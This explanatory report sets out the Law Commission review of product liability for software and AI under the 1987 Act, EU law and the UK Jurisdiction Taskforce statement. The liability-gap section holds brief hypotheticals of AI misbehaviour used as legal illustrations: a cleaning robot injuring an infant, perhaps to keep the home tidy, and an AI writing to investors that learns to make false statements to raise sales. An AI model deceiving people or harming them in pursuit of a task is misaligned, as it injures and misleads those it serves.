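# The Law Commission of England and Wales's review of product liability for software and AI

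## The 1987 Act and how the review came about

The Law Commission is an independent body that keeps the law of England and Wales under review and recommends reforms. Parliament decides whether to enact them.

Since 2025 the Commission has been reviewing product liability, the law under which a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the businesses behind it. The main statute is Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act). It imposes strict liability, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. On 8 October 2026 the Commission published a consultation paper with provisional proposals for reform, including one to treat software and AI systems as products. The proposals are not yet law, and the 1987 Act still applies in its current form.

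### A claim under the 1987 Act

For example, a kettle's handle might come off in ordinary use and boiling water scald the owner's guest. The guest did not buy the kettle and has no contract with anyone. To succeed under the 1987 Act, the guest must show that the kettle is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused damage of a kind the Act covers, and that the defendant is someone the Act lists as liable.

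The kettle is a product, and so is its handle, because the Act's definition includes component parts and raw materials. If a separate company made the handle, the guest can sue that company as well as the one that assembled the kettle.

A product has a defect if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court looks at all the circumstances, including how the producer marketed the product, what warnings came with it, what people might reasonably be expected to do with it, and when the producer supplied it. If a manufacturer releases a kettle with a stronger handle the following year, that alone does not make the earlier one defective. Courts have interpreted this test in a small number of cases.

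Under the Act, damage means death, personal injury, or loss of or damage to property. A scald from a defective kettle qualifies. A worktop ruined by the kettle also qualifies if it is the sort of property people ordinarily have for private use, the person who suffers the loss uses it mainly for that purpose, and the award for property would exceed £275. A café could not recover for its worktop because it uses it for business. The Act excludes damage to the defective product itself, so the cost of a new kettle does not qualify. It also excludes purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is lost or damaged.

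The defect need only be a partial cause of the damage. If the guest was also at fault, the ordinary rules on contributory negligence apply and the court can reduce the award.

The guest can claim against the producer, normally the manufacturer, against any business that holds itself out as the producer by putting its own name or mark on the product, and against any business that imported the product into the United Kingdom to supply it to others. An ordinary shop is liable only if the guest cannot practicably identify those businesses and asks the shop within a reasonable time to name one or more of them, and the shop neither does so nor names its own supplier. Where several defendants are liable for the same damage, the guest can recover the whole sum from any one of them. No contract term or notice can exclude this liability.

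The most contested defence under the Act is the development risks defence, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. The Act also sets a limit, called the long-stop, which prevents any claim from beginning more than ten years after supply.

The effect of strict liability is clearest in comparison with negligence, the general fault-based claim. *Studying tort law*, a student guide from The Student Lawyer, traces the modern form of negligence to Donoghue v Stevenson. In negligence, the guest would have to show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable steps, and caused the injury by that failure. If the factory tested its handles properly but missed one with a hairline crack, the manufacturer could fairly answer that it took reasonable care. Under the 1987 Act that answer fails, because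 the kettle was less safe than people were entitled to expect and good quality control is not a listed defence.

Negligence is still useful because it can cover damage to the café's worktop and has no £275 threshold. The 1987 Act preserves negligence claims, so a claimant can sue under the Act and in negligence at the same time.

Strict liability can also help claimants less than its name suggests. A consumer need not prove fault but must still prove that the product is defective, as the law firm Weightmans points out in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* project page, the reported case law is limited and suggests significant evidential hurdles over defect and causation in complex technical cases. A claimant whose injury came from a program may have nothing to examine that is comparable to a broken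 handle, which an engineer can put under a microscope.

### Is software "goods"?

That claimant must first show that the program is a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Under section 45, goods include substances, growing crops, things attached to land, and ships, aircraft and vehicles. Software is not on the list, but the word "includes" leaves the list open, so the omission does not settle the matter. However, everything on the list is physical, and the drafters named electricity separately, which is some evidence that they did not expect "goods" alone to cover intangible things.

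When software is built into an object, a court can often avoid deciding whether the software itself is a product. If a kettle's control program fails to cut the power and the kettle catches fire, the claimant can sue the kettle's manufacturer on the basis that the kettle was defective. The court would have to decide the question if the claimant sued a separate company that wrote the code, because that company is a "producer" only if the code counts as a product in its own right.

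A claim about software that people download or use online cannot rely on a defect in a physical object. If someone follows dangerous advice from a health app on a phone that works properly, no object is defective. Their claim under the 1987 Act fails at the first step unless the app itself counts as "goods".

English courts have considered the meaning of "goods" mainly in commercial disputes under other statutes. In 1996 the Court of Appeal decided a case between St Albans council and the computer company ICL over a faulty program for administering the community charge, then a local tax. All three judges held ICL liable for breach of contract. One of them, Sir Iain Glidewell, also considered whether software counts as goods. He said that a disc does, but "a program, of itself, is not".

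Glidewell then imagined a car repair manual with a wrong instruction that leads readers to wreck their engines. The instructions are an integral part of the manual, so the manual is defective goods. Glidewell saw no logical reason to treat a disc carrying a faulty program differently. In the St Albans case, however, ICL often sent an employee who brought a disc and loaded the program personally. On that basis, the council had received a program but no goods. Glidewell would have protected the council anyway, by reading into the contract a term that the program be reasonably fit for its purpose. Such a term does not help a bystander, who has no contract with the supplier.

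These remarks were obiter, meaning the outcome did not depend on them, but later courts took them up. The Society for Computers and Law's *Supply of Software not Sale of Goods* describes a consistent distinction in the cases between software on a disk, which can be a sale of goods, and software delivered only electronically, which is not.

The Software Incubator litigation tested that distinction. Computer Associates supplied its software by download and in 2013 engaged The Software Incubator to promote it. The relationship ended within months, and The Software Incubator claimed compensation under 1993 regulations that protect commercial agents who deal in goods. The High Court held that the downloaded software was goods, but the Court of Appeal disagreed (UK Supreme Court, *Computer Associates (UK) Ltd (Respondent) v The Software Incubator Ltd (Appellant)* case summary). Brick Court Chambers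 (2018), a group of barristers, predicted on the day of the appeal ruling that it would matter well beyond agency law. According to SCL's *Is Software Goods, or even Property?*, the appeal judges had some sympathy for giving software its own legal category but thought this was a job for legislation.

The Supreme Court referred the point to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which disagreed with the Court of Appeal. It ruled in 2021 that supplying software electronically for a fee, under a licence of unlimited duration, is a "sale of goods" under the directive on commercial agents, as SCL's *CJEU confirms downloaded software with perpetual licence is sale of goods* (2021) summarises. The parties then withdrew the appeal. *The Software Incubator saga* (2024), by the law firm HCR Law, notes that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled and that the effect of the European decision in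 the UK remains uncertain.

Neither case interprets the 1987 Act. Both were about money lost under commercial contracts, and a judge hearing an injury claim could reasonably give "goods" a different meaning in a statute about safety. Even the European ruling, the most favourable authority for a claimant, covers a permanent licence that somebody paid for. Using a chatbot through a browser, free or by monthly subscription, is quite different. The safest reading of the present law is that a claim over downloaded or online software might succeed but is not certain to.

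### Safety rules are a different body of law

Product liability is easy to confuse with product safety regulation, partly because the 1987 Act deals with both. Part 1 covers civil liability. Part 2, as LexisNexis' *Product liability* overview explains, lets ministers make safety regulations and carries criminal liability, and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 separately require that consumer products not be dangerous. The law firm Mills & Reeve likewise distinguishes a criminal offence under the 2005 regulations from a civil product liability claim.

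Safety rules govern whether the kettle may go on sale, and the authorities can enforce them before the handle has hurt anyone. Part 1 of the 1987 Act applies only once the guest has been scalded, and its remedy is compensation. Obeying the safety rules does not by itself protect a manufacturer from a claim. Compliance with a legal requirement is a defence only if the defect is attributable to that compliance.

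Parliament updated product safety law first, by passing the Product Regulation and Metrology Act in July 2025. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Act contains no specific proposals for reforming strict liability. Its definition of a product covers tangible items. That definition does not control the meaning of "goods" in the 1987 Act, and it does not resolve the doubt about whether "goods" includes downloaded software.

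### From the 1985 directive to a new European model

The Law Commission first reported on liability for defective products nearly fifty years ago, but the present regime comes from a European directive. The European Community adopted the directive on 25 July 1985, and Parliament passed Part 1 of the 1987 Act to comply with it. Even after Brexit, the Act requires courts to interpret it with that purpose in mind.

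The European Union has since repealed and replaced the 1985 directive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024 (the 2024 EU Directive), which expressly treats software as a product, including updates and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* The new directive applies only to products that businesses place on the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, so EU courts will apply both sets of rules for some years.

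Great Britain has no obligation to adopt the 2024 EU Directive, but Northern Ireland still applies some EU rules on goods under the post-Brexit settlement. It has its own version of the 1987 regime, the Consumer Protection (Northern Ireland) Order 1987. According to *Product Liability reform*, a briefing on the review by the law firm CMS, Northern Ireland will transpose the Directive by 9 December 2026. After that, a company selling the same app in Belfast and Birmingham will face a clear rule in Belfast, while the law in Birmingham will remain unsettled.

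### How the review began

There was pressure for reform in the UK before the new directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke traces the review to the Law Commission's 2021 consultation on its next work programme and to separate consultations by the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the government's product regulator, all of which showed support for reforming the 1987 Act. In 2023 the government raised possible liability reform in its Product Safety Review. The law firm Freshfields, in *UK product liability reform* (2025), calls this "a false start". The 2025 safety statute that followed left out liability.

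The Law Commission announced the review on 31 July 2025, the same day it published a discussion paper on AI and the law. Its stated reason was that the product liability regime had not kept pace with digital technology. Substantive work started that September, according to the law firm RPC's *Product liability and recall* guidance.

The Law Commission began with its *Product Liability Initial Scoping Questionnaire*, which had three questions: whether the regime works well, how it should change if it does not, and whether the respondent was worried about possible reforms. The Commission promised not to quote or attribute the answers, hoping for franker and quicker replies. The original deadline was 14 November 2025, but a second briefing from CMS gives 31 December.

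By then the Commission had already published its terms of reference, on 8 December 2025. They do not leave much doubt about whether reform is needed. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* terms describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", in part because of technological progress, and then set out seven issues, without closing the list:

1. Should "product" include software even when nobody supplies it on a physical medium, and what should happen when the producer or a third party modifies a product?
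2. Does the definition of "defect" need to change, given how hard defects can be to establish and given the nature of technologies such as AI?
3. Should the definition of "producer", and the range of businesses that may be liable, be different?
4. Should the ten-year long-stop be longer for harm that stays hidden, and how should it work for software that keeps receiving updates?
5. Should the "state of the art" rule change for products that their makers can improve after supply?
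6. Is the claimant's burden too heavy, particularly where an AI system is opaque even to its developers, or acts autonomously and adapts?
7. Should "damage" extend to the destruction or corruption of data?

In the fifth item, the terms of reference use "state of the art" to mean the rule, illustrated earlier with the kettle, that a safer later product does not prove an earlier one defective. Lawyers often use the phrase for the development risks defence instead. In the 1987 Act, the rule is part of the definition of defect, while the development risks defence is one of the defences. Software updates make the rule harder to apply because it assumes that a product is finished when it leaves the factory. A software producer may be able to repair a program on every customer's device after selling it, which a kettle manufacturer cannot easily do with kettles it has already sold.

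The terms of reference also require the Commission to weigh protection and innovation against each other, and to consider the adoption of emerging technologies in its own right. Insurers are relevant too, because they need a clear regime to price the risk. The review covers the law of England and Wales, but the Commission undertook to consult in Scotland and Northern Ireland and to record relevant differences.

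### Where the review stands

The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation paper followed on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals cover all seven issues, starting with a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems. The Department for Business and Trade sponsored the review when it began, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsors it now. Anyone may respond until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report, with recommendations to Parliament, in late 2027.

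Changing the law would take longer. The 1987 Act once contained a power to modify Part 1, but the government removed it at the end of 2020 as part of the Brexit changes. A reform of this size would therefore probably be made through a new Act of Parliament.

Ministers have started to build on the project before it has finished. In the budget of 28 October 2026, they promised a consultation in 2027 on insecure technology and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that this work will draw on the Law Commission's review. It is not yet clear which department will lead the work, or whether ministers are considering civil claims, statutory duties on software vendors, or both.

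## What the 2025 discussion paper says about AI and liability

The Law Commission published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025), on the day it announced the review. *AI and the Law* surveys the legal problems that AI may cause in private, criminal and public law, and contains no proposals for reform. The Commission wrote it for a wide audience, kept it "intentionally high-level", and hoped it would help to identify the areas of law most in need of change. The Commission mentions product liability only briefly, but it also explains how someone harmed by an AI system might find that nobody is legally responsible, which bears directly on whether strict liability should extend to software.

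The Commission organises the problems around three themes: autonomy and adaptiveness, interaction with and reliance on AI, and training and data.

Autonomy is a system's ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, and adaptiveness is its ability to learn and so change its outputs over time. Older programs applied rules that people had written, so the same input produced the same output. Modern systems learn from data how to do a task, and developers cannot always predict what the systems will do.

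It is sometimes clear whether a professional should have relied on AI. A lawyer who cites court decisions that a chatbot invented is at fault, because citations are easy to check. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system's diagnosis of a tumour faces a harder decision. The Commission cites a study of chest X-rays by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in which an AI system working alone diagnosed 92% of cases accurately, compared with 74% for radiologists working alone and 72% for radiologists with AI assistance. If a system is usually better than the doctor, a patient could argue that ignoring it was careless.

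Training and data raise problems of copyright, data protection and bias. The Commission's example of bias is an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare spending to estimate how much care they needed. Black and white patients who had spent the same amount did not necessarily have the same needs, so the algorithm rated too few very sick Black patients as high-need. That error was traceable because the measures the algorithm used were known. In an opaque system, even developers who had tested it fully could miss similar bias.

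### How a liability gap could arise

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. If it causes harm for which no person or company is liable, there is a liability gap. The Commission thinks such gaps could arise, mainly with highly autonomous and adaptive systems.

Besides duty, breach and causation, a claimant in negligence must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. To test these requirements, the Law Commission imagines a household robot that cleans without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable standard. It then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. It might have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or determined that the home would be cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

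The makers could argue that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable. The Commission sees a difficulty with this, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact way the injury happens need not be. A robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant in some way. The claim is more likely to fail on breach, because the makers were not negligent if they took all reasonable precautions, however serious the injury.

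The family must also prove causation, which means showing that the infant would have escaped injury but for something the makers did wrong. If nobody can explain what the robot did, it is hard to show that different training would have prevented it. The makers might also argue that the robot's unexpected act was an intervening cause, a new event that breaks the link between their conduct and the injury.

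The Commission uses the robot only to illustrate negligence. Because the robot is a physical product, the family could also sue its manufacturer under the 1987 Act. As with the kettle handle, careful testing would not defeat the claim, although the manufacturer could still raise the Act's defences.

Opacity, the difficulty of explaining why an AI system produced a particular output, makes causation harder to prove. Sometimes the system's workings are secret. In the Wisconsin case of State v Loomis, a court sentenced a man partly on a program's estimate of how likely he was to reoffend. He could not examine the program's method because it was a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court dismissed his challenge. Even with full access, experts may be unable to explain a large model's behaviour because it is so complex, and an injured person may not be able to afford experts.

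Some commentators see a double standard here, since nobody expects people to explain their decisions in terms of neurons. The Commission mentions this objection in its notes, and its main text suggests a partial reply: people can give their reasons when asked, but an AI model's account of its own output is not necessarily reliable.

The supply chain complicates the first step, duty. In the Commission's example, a healthcare provider orders an AI diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor takes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and fine-tunes it, training it further for a specific job. A specialist firm helps prepare the data, and a software developer writes the program around the model. The provider's staff use the finished system, and it harms a patient.

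The provider probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it did not breach that duty if it used the system as intended and acted reasonably. The data firm may have caused the error but may be too remote from the patient to owe a duty. The same doubt applies to the software developer and the company that built the foundation model. The patient could therefore struggle to show that any one defendant both owed a duty and breached it, even if several were careless.

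Long supply chains existed well before AI. In Donoghue v Stevenson, the drinker of a bottle of ginger beer that contained a snail had a claim against the distant manufacturer. The product liability laws of the 1980s went further, partly to place responsibility on the businesses best able to reduce harm and insure against it. In an endnote, however, the Commission says it thinks it "doubtful" that the 1987 Act applies to software, and unlikely that the producer of a software-only AI system could currently be liable under it. If the diagnostic system is only software, the patient probably lacks the alternative claim that the infant's family has.

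Gaps could also appear in criminal law. The Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without human checks and learns that making false statements increases sales. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly can be an offence, but the company's staff did not know about them and may not have foreseen the risk.

The Commission asks whether a particular gap in liability is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of liability. It does not assume that Parliament should close every gap, since people and companies already cause some harm for which nobody is liable.

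### Legal personality for AI

The Commission discusses only one possible reform at any length, which is for Parliament to give some AI systems legal personality. It calls this option "perhaps radical". Legal personality allows an entity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Companies have it, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. Legal persons can have different rights and obligations, so an AI system's could be narrower than a company's.

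If an AI system had legal personality, it could be sued, which might fill some liability gaps. The Commission gives two further arguments in favour. Developers might innovate more if the law separated their liability from that of their systems, and systems that could be held liable might have an incentive to behave safely. However, developers could use their systems as "liability shields" to escape claims they ought to face. An AI system would also need money or other assets to pay damages, and allowing it to hold them would be complicated.

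To give AI systems legal personality, lawmakers would have to decide which ones qualify. An AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself seems a more plausible candidate than a spam filter. Theorists have suggested tests of autonomy, awareness and intentionality. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether such systems should have owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability. If so, the Commission expects that something like company registration and disclosure would be needed.

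In July 2025 the Commission thought it unclear whether any existing AI system was advanced enough to justify legal personality, but it raised the option because AI was developing quickly. If Parliament granted AI systems legal personality, courts would still need a standard of care for a defendant that is better than a human professional at some tasks and worse at others. In the robot case, the family would have a defendant to sue but might still fail to prove a breach of duty.

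### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, has since taken a more confident view. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, consulted on a draft legal statement in early 2026 and published the final version on 7 July. The statement covers only private law and unintended harm. It is not binding, but Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it, notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

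The two projects shared personnel but had different tasks. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, lists Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's discussion paper, in the same expert group. The Commission was looking for places where the law might fail, while the taskforce was predicting how judges would apply existing law.

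In the final statement, the taskforce finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI. It distinguishes between businesses in the supply chain when considering who owes a duty of care, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains. The developer of a narrow tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot, and harmful. A foundation model developer probably owes no duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

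The final version also adds a passage that partly addresses the Commission's hospital example. Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for certain functions even after handing them to someone else. An NHS trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool could not avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer, so the patient would not have to work out whom to sue. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer.

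Such a duty may not help the patient if everyone was careful. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, say these duties are rare and make the organisation liable for the *negligence* of whoever performed the function. On that description, the patient must still show that somebody in the chain was careless.

The taskforce thinks the ordinary "but for" test of causation will often work. Experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have changed the result. If a defendant failed to keep relevant records, a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour. In Fairchild, where science could not show which exposure had caused a claimant's mesothelioma, the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that courts could take a similar approach to AI.

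The taskforce also added a discussion of "material contribution" to the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). This rule can apply when several parties, each in breach of duty, contribute to a single harm. The taskforce's example is two waste plants, one operated by humans and one by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. Both this rule and Fairchild relax proof of causation, but the claimant must still prove a breach, and the robot claim would probably fail on that point.

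The taskforce is firmer about intervening causes. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That makes it harder for developers to avoid liability by arguing that the system's own act was an intervening cause. But the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability for the most autonomous systems without developing the law further.

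### Objections to the statement

*Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) is the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' February response to the draft. The association doubted that judges would relax the rules on causation as readily as the taskforce expected. Until they do, law firms take a large risk by accepting such cases, so injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. The association also feared that a court might treat behaviour an AI system had learned for itself as an intervening cause, leaving a "justice gap". The passage that Pinsent Masons quotes from the final version gives some reassurance on this point, but it has an exception for unforeseeable acts, so the argument could still be made.

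The association's sharpest criticism concerned physical products. In the draft, the taskforce did not expect AI to complicate product liability claims. It gave the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house, where the claimant need only show that the fridge was defective, whether the fault lay in its AI system or in a capacitor. The association called this misleading. It predicted that the manufacturer would blame the maker of the AI chip, probably a company abroad, leaving the claimant with a long and costly dispute.

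The manufacturer should not escape liability merely by blaming the chip, any more than the company that assembled the kettle would by blaming the handle. The association has a stronger argument about evidence. If the fridge overheats after a software update, the owner still has the fridge but probably cannot access the code. The inferences that the taskforce describes may help at trial, but the owner first needs enough evidence to start a claim. None of the four main additions that Mishcon de Reya identify in the final version deals with access to software before a claim begins.

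In a comment on the final version, A&O Shearman questions the taskforce's comparison of AI developers to knife manufacturers, who are not generally liable when criminals misuse their products. The firm points out that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage, but it still expects successful claims against developers of general-purpose AI to be very rare.

On 14 September 2026, two months after the final statement, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a less optimistic conclusion than the taskforce. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that gaps in regulation would leave some people without redress, and objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the often less powerful businesses that deploy their systems. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the work of regulators,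 so its findings do not show that the taskforce misread the law of negligence. However, they are relevant to the taskforce's expectation that contracts will usually settle who pays within a supply chain, since a powerful developer can often dictate the terms.

### Standalone software

The taskforce and the Commission largely agree about software that is not part of a physical product. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce considers in the final statement that pure software and AI supplied as a service are unlikely to count as "goods" under the 1987 Act. That would exclude most chatbots from the Act. The taskforce refers to the Law Commission's review but recommends no change of its own. Whittaker describes the restriction to tangible goods as a gap that may require legislation.

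For now, someone injured after following a chatbot's advice will usually have to prove that a person or company was careless. If no one was, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), so the injured person bears the loss.

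## Which products, defendants and harms would be covered

Under the Law Commission's October 2026 proposals, someone injured by a chatbot's advice could bring a claim without proving carelessness. They would still have to show that the chatbot is a product, that the defendant is a business the reformed Act makes liable, and that the Act covers the harm. The Commission proposes to widen all three categories.

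### Products and supply

The proposed definition of "product" includes software, AI systems, and "the design components and features of social media and other online platforms". An AI system would count whether it is supplied on a physical medium, built into a machine or delivered digitally. Claimants would no longer have to argue, as in the St Albans case, about whether a program counts as goods when the customer receives no disc.

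The Commission would also expand the definition of "supply". The 1987 Act lists ways of supplying goods, such as selling, hiring out, lending and giving them away. A producer who never supplied the product to anyone has a defence, and the date of supply helps to determine how safe the product had to be. The list fits physical goods better than chatbots, which can stay on the developer's servers while people use them through a web page. Under the proposal, a business would supply a product however it delivers it, "including by download or other digital means". The phrase "other digital means" seems meant to cover use through a browser.

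| Example | Under the 1987 Act now | As proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a toy | The toy is a product. The chatbot probably is not a product in its own right. | Both are products. |
| The same chatbot in a browser | Probably not a product | Product |
| Downloaded app | Uncertain | Product |
| Recommender algorithm, which chooses the posts a social media user sees | Probably not a product | Product, as software or as a design feature of a platform |

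For the toy, the main effect would be that a child's family, who can already sue the manufacturer, could also sue the company that made the chatbot, which might be easier to find or better able to pay. For the browser chatbot, the proposal would probably allow a claim under the Act where none exists now.

Platform design is the most novel item in the definition. In July 2025 the barrister Harry Lambert argued that social media platforms could already be products under the 1987 Act, according to the New Law Journal's *Platforms on trial* (2025). He said that platforms do more than pass on "pure information" because companies engineer them, and that the risks, especially to children, are foreseeable. Under the Commission's definition, claimants would not first have to establish that platforms are products.

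However, the proposed wording refers to a platform's design and features and does not mention users' posts. A claimant would probably have to show that the way the platform selected or presented the posts was unsafe, which could be hard to separate from their content. If a feed shows a teenager hundreds of videos about extreme dieting, the algorithm causes the repetition, but the same repetition would do little harm if the videos were about gardening.

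The 2024 EU Directive has no equivalent wording on platform design. A claimant would have to rely on its general coverage of software, which may include a recommender algorithm.

### Services, information and open-source software

Strict liability for products does not usually extend to services. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a patient in Besançon who was burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery. It held that the 1985 directive did not govern the hospital's liability, because the hospital had not made the mattress but had used it to provide a service. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that uses another company's AI system to read scans. If the system is a product, an injured patient could bring a strict liability claim against its maker, but would normally need to prove negligence against the hospital.

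Digital products complicate this distinction because many depend on a continuing service. The 2024 EU Directive deals with some of these cases by treating a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, such as a live traffic feed for a navigation device. The Law Commission's list of key proposals has no separate item on services, although its definition of "product" could apply to the software that runs them.

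Whether wrong information can make a product defective is a harder question for chatbots. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the physical paper. English courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it, and it is in tension with Sir Iain Glidewell's view that a car manual containing a wrong instruction is defective goods.

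The explanatory recitals to the 2024 EU Directive take the same approach as the newspaper case, stating that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that its system's answers are also only information. The claimant could reply that the product is the system that generates the answers. Giving advice is incidental to a newspaper as a physical object, but answering questions is a chatbot's purpose, so a tendency to give dangerous answers looks like a defect in the chatbot itself. The claimant's argument seems better. If it failed, bringing AI systems into the Act would do little for people injured by a chatbot's bad advice.

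Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, usually for free. The Commission's list of key proposals does not include one on open-source software, but the 1987 Act has a defence for people who supply a product outside any business and without a view to profit. The Commission proposes to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products, so a volunteer who publishes code would probably have some protection.

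The 2024 EU Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, including the free part. An AI company that releases a model for free download to attract paying customers would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

### Who could be sued

The present list of defendants works best when a business imports the product into the United Kingdom and sells it here. Suppose someone instead uses an online marketplace to order a kettle from an overseas seller, whose stock is in a British warehouse run by another company. The manufacturer is abroad and hard to sue, and neither the marketplace nor the warehouse company made the kettle, put its name on it or imported it for resale.

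The Commission proposes to add three kinds of potentially liable business:

- **fulfilment service providers**, which store, pack and send out goods for sellers
- **online marketplaces**, which let sellers reach buyers through their sites
- **UK authorised representatives**, which overseas manufacturers appoint to act for them in the UK.

The 2024 EU Directive also covers these three groups, but on different terms. A claimant can always sue the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable, and a fulfilment service provider is liable only if there is no importer or representative in the EU. A marketplace is liable only if it gives the average consumer the impression that it, or a trader under its control, is providing the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier,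 within a month of the claimant's request.

If Parliament adopted a similar order of liability, the marketplace would often be a last resort. Its burden would be modest, and the person with the burn would at least get the name of someone to claim against. A stricter rule would give marketplaces more reason to check what they list, but they would probably pass on the cost through higher fees.

These additions help less with software, because an overseas company can supply a chatbot directly to people in Birmingham without a warehouse, a marketplace or a UK representative. An app store is more like a marketplace, and whether it would be liable will depend on how the legislation defines "marketplace".

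### Changes made after supply

The 1987 Act deals poorly with products that somebody alters after the manufacturer supplies them. If a repair business rewires a kettle and makes it dangerous, the manufacturer has a defence because the defect did not exist when it supplied the kettle. The repairer did not manufacture the kettle, so it may not be a "producer". The injured person might then have only a claim in negligence.

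The Law Commission proposes to clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product. The 2024 EU Directive, one possible model, treats a business as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. The business can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product it did not change.

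Under the Directive, a modification is substantial if product safety rules classify it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Control is especially important for software. Freshfields note that the Directive extends liability while a product remains within the manufacturer's control, for example through software updates. Under the Directive, a manufacturer also keeps control over changes that it authorises others to make.

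### A developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer

These rules overlap in an AI supply chain. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a second firm fine-tunes it on medical texts, and an online pharmacy offers the result as an app under its own name. The app wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer suffers internal bleeding.

The pharmacy is the easiest defendant because it put its own name on the app. Once the app counts as a product, it should not matter that the pharmacy wrote none of the code. If a pharmacist had instead consulted the system privately and then advised the customer in person, the pharmacy would look more like the hospital with the heated mattress.

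The fine-tuning firm could be liable as the maker of a component, since the fine-tuned model is part of the app. The customer could also argue that the firm substantially modified the developer's model. Under the EU test, training a general model to answer questions about medicines might well count as a substantial modification, because it gives the model a specialised purpose and new risks, but training it to write in a friendlier tone probably would not. If the developer had authorised the fine-tuning, or carried it out on its own servers at the firm's request, the change would be within the developer's control, and the developer could remain liable too.

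The original developer also made a component. Its best defence may be the existing one for component makers, which applies if the defect is wholly attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's maker. The developer could try to show that its model gave the right answer about the two medicines until the other firm fine-tuned it. The defence would be much weaker if the original model made the same mistake.

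The customer would largely avoid the difficulty that long supply chains cause in negligence claims. If the app is defective, they can recover the whole sum from the pharmacy without finding out which of the three businesses introduced the error.

The pharmacy would then want to recover some of the money from the developer, but its contract might prevent that. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers in this way. It argued that deployers are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm, and that responsibility should lie with those who are.

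The Commission's proposals would only partly answer this objection. The injured customer could sue the developer directly, and the 1987 Act prevents the developer from excluding that liability. But the Act does not stop the developer from requiring the pharmacy to reimburse it for any damages, and the Commission's key proposals do not limit such terms. A developer with enough bargaining power could therefore still make the pharmacy bear the final cost.

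The committee focused mainly on regulation. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that its recommendations would place due diligence duties on AI developers as well as deployers. These duties would apply before anyone is hurt, and a developer could not meet them by obtaining an indemnity from a pharmacy.

Under EU rules, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that firm. This may help a start-up sell to a large manufacturer, but it does not help a small deployer that buys from a large AI developer, which is the situation that concerned the committee.

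### Psychiatric harm

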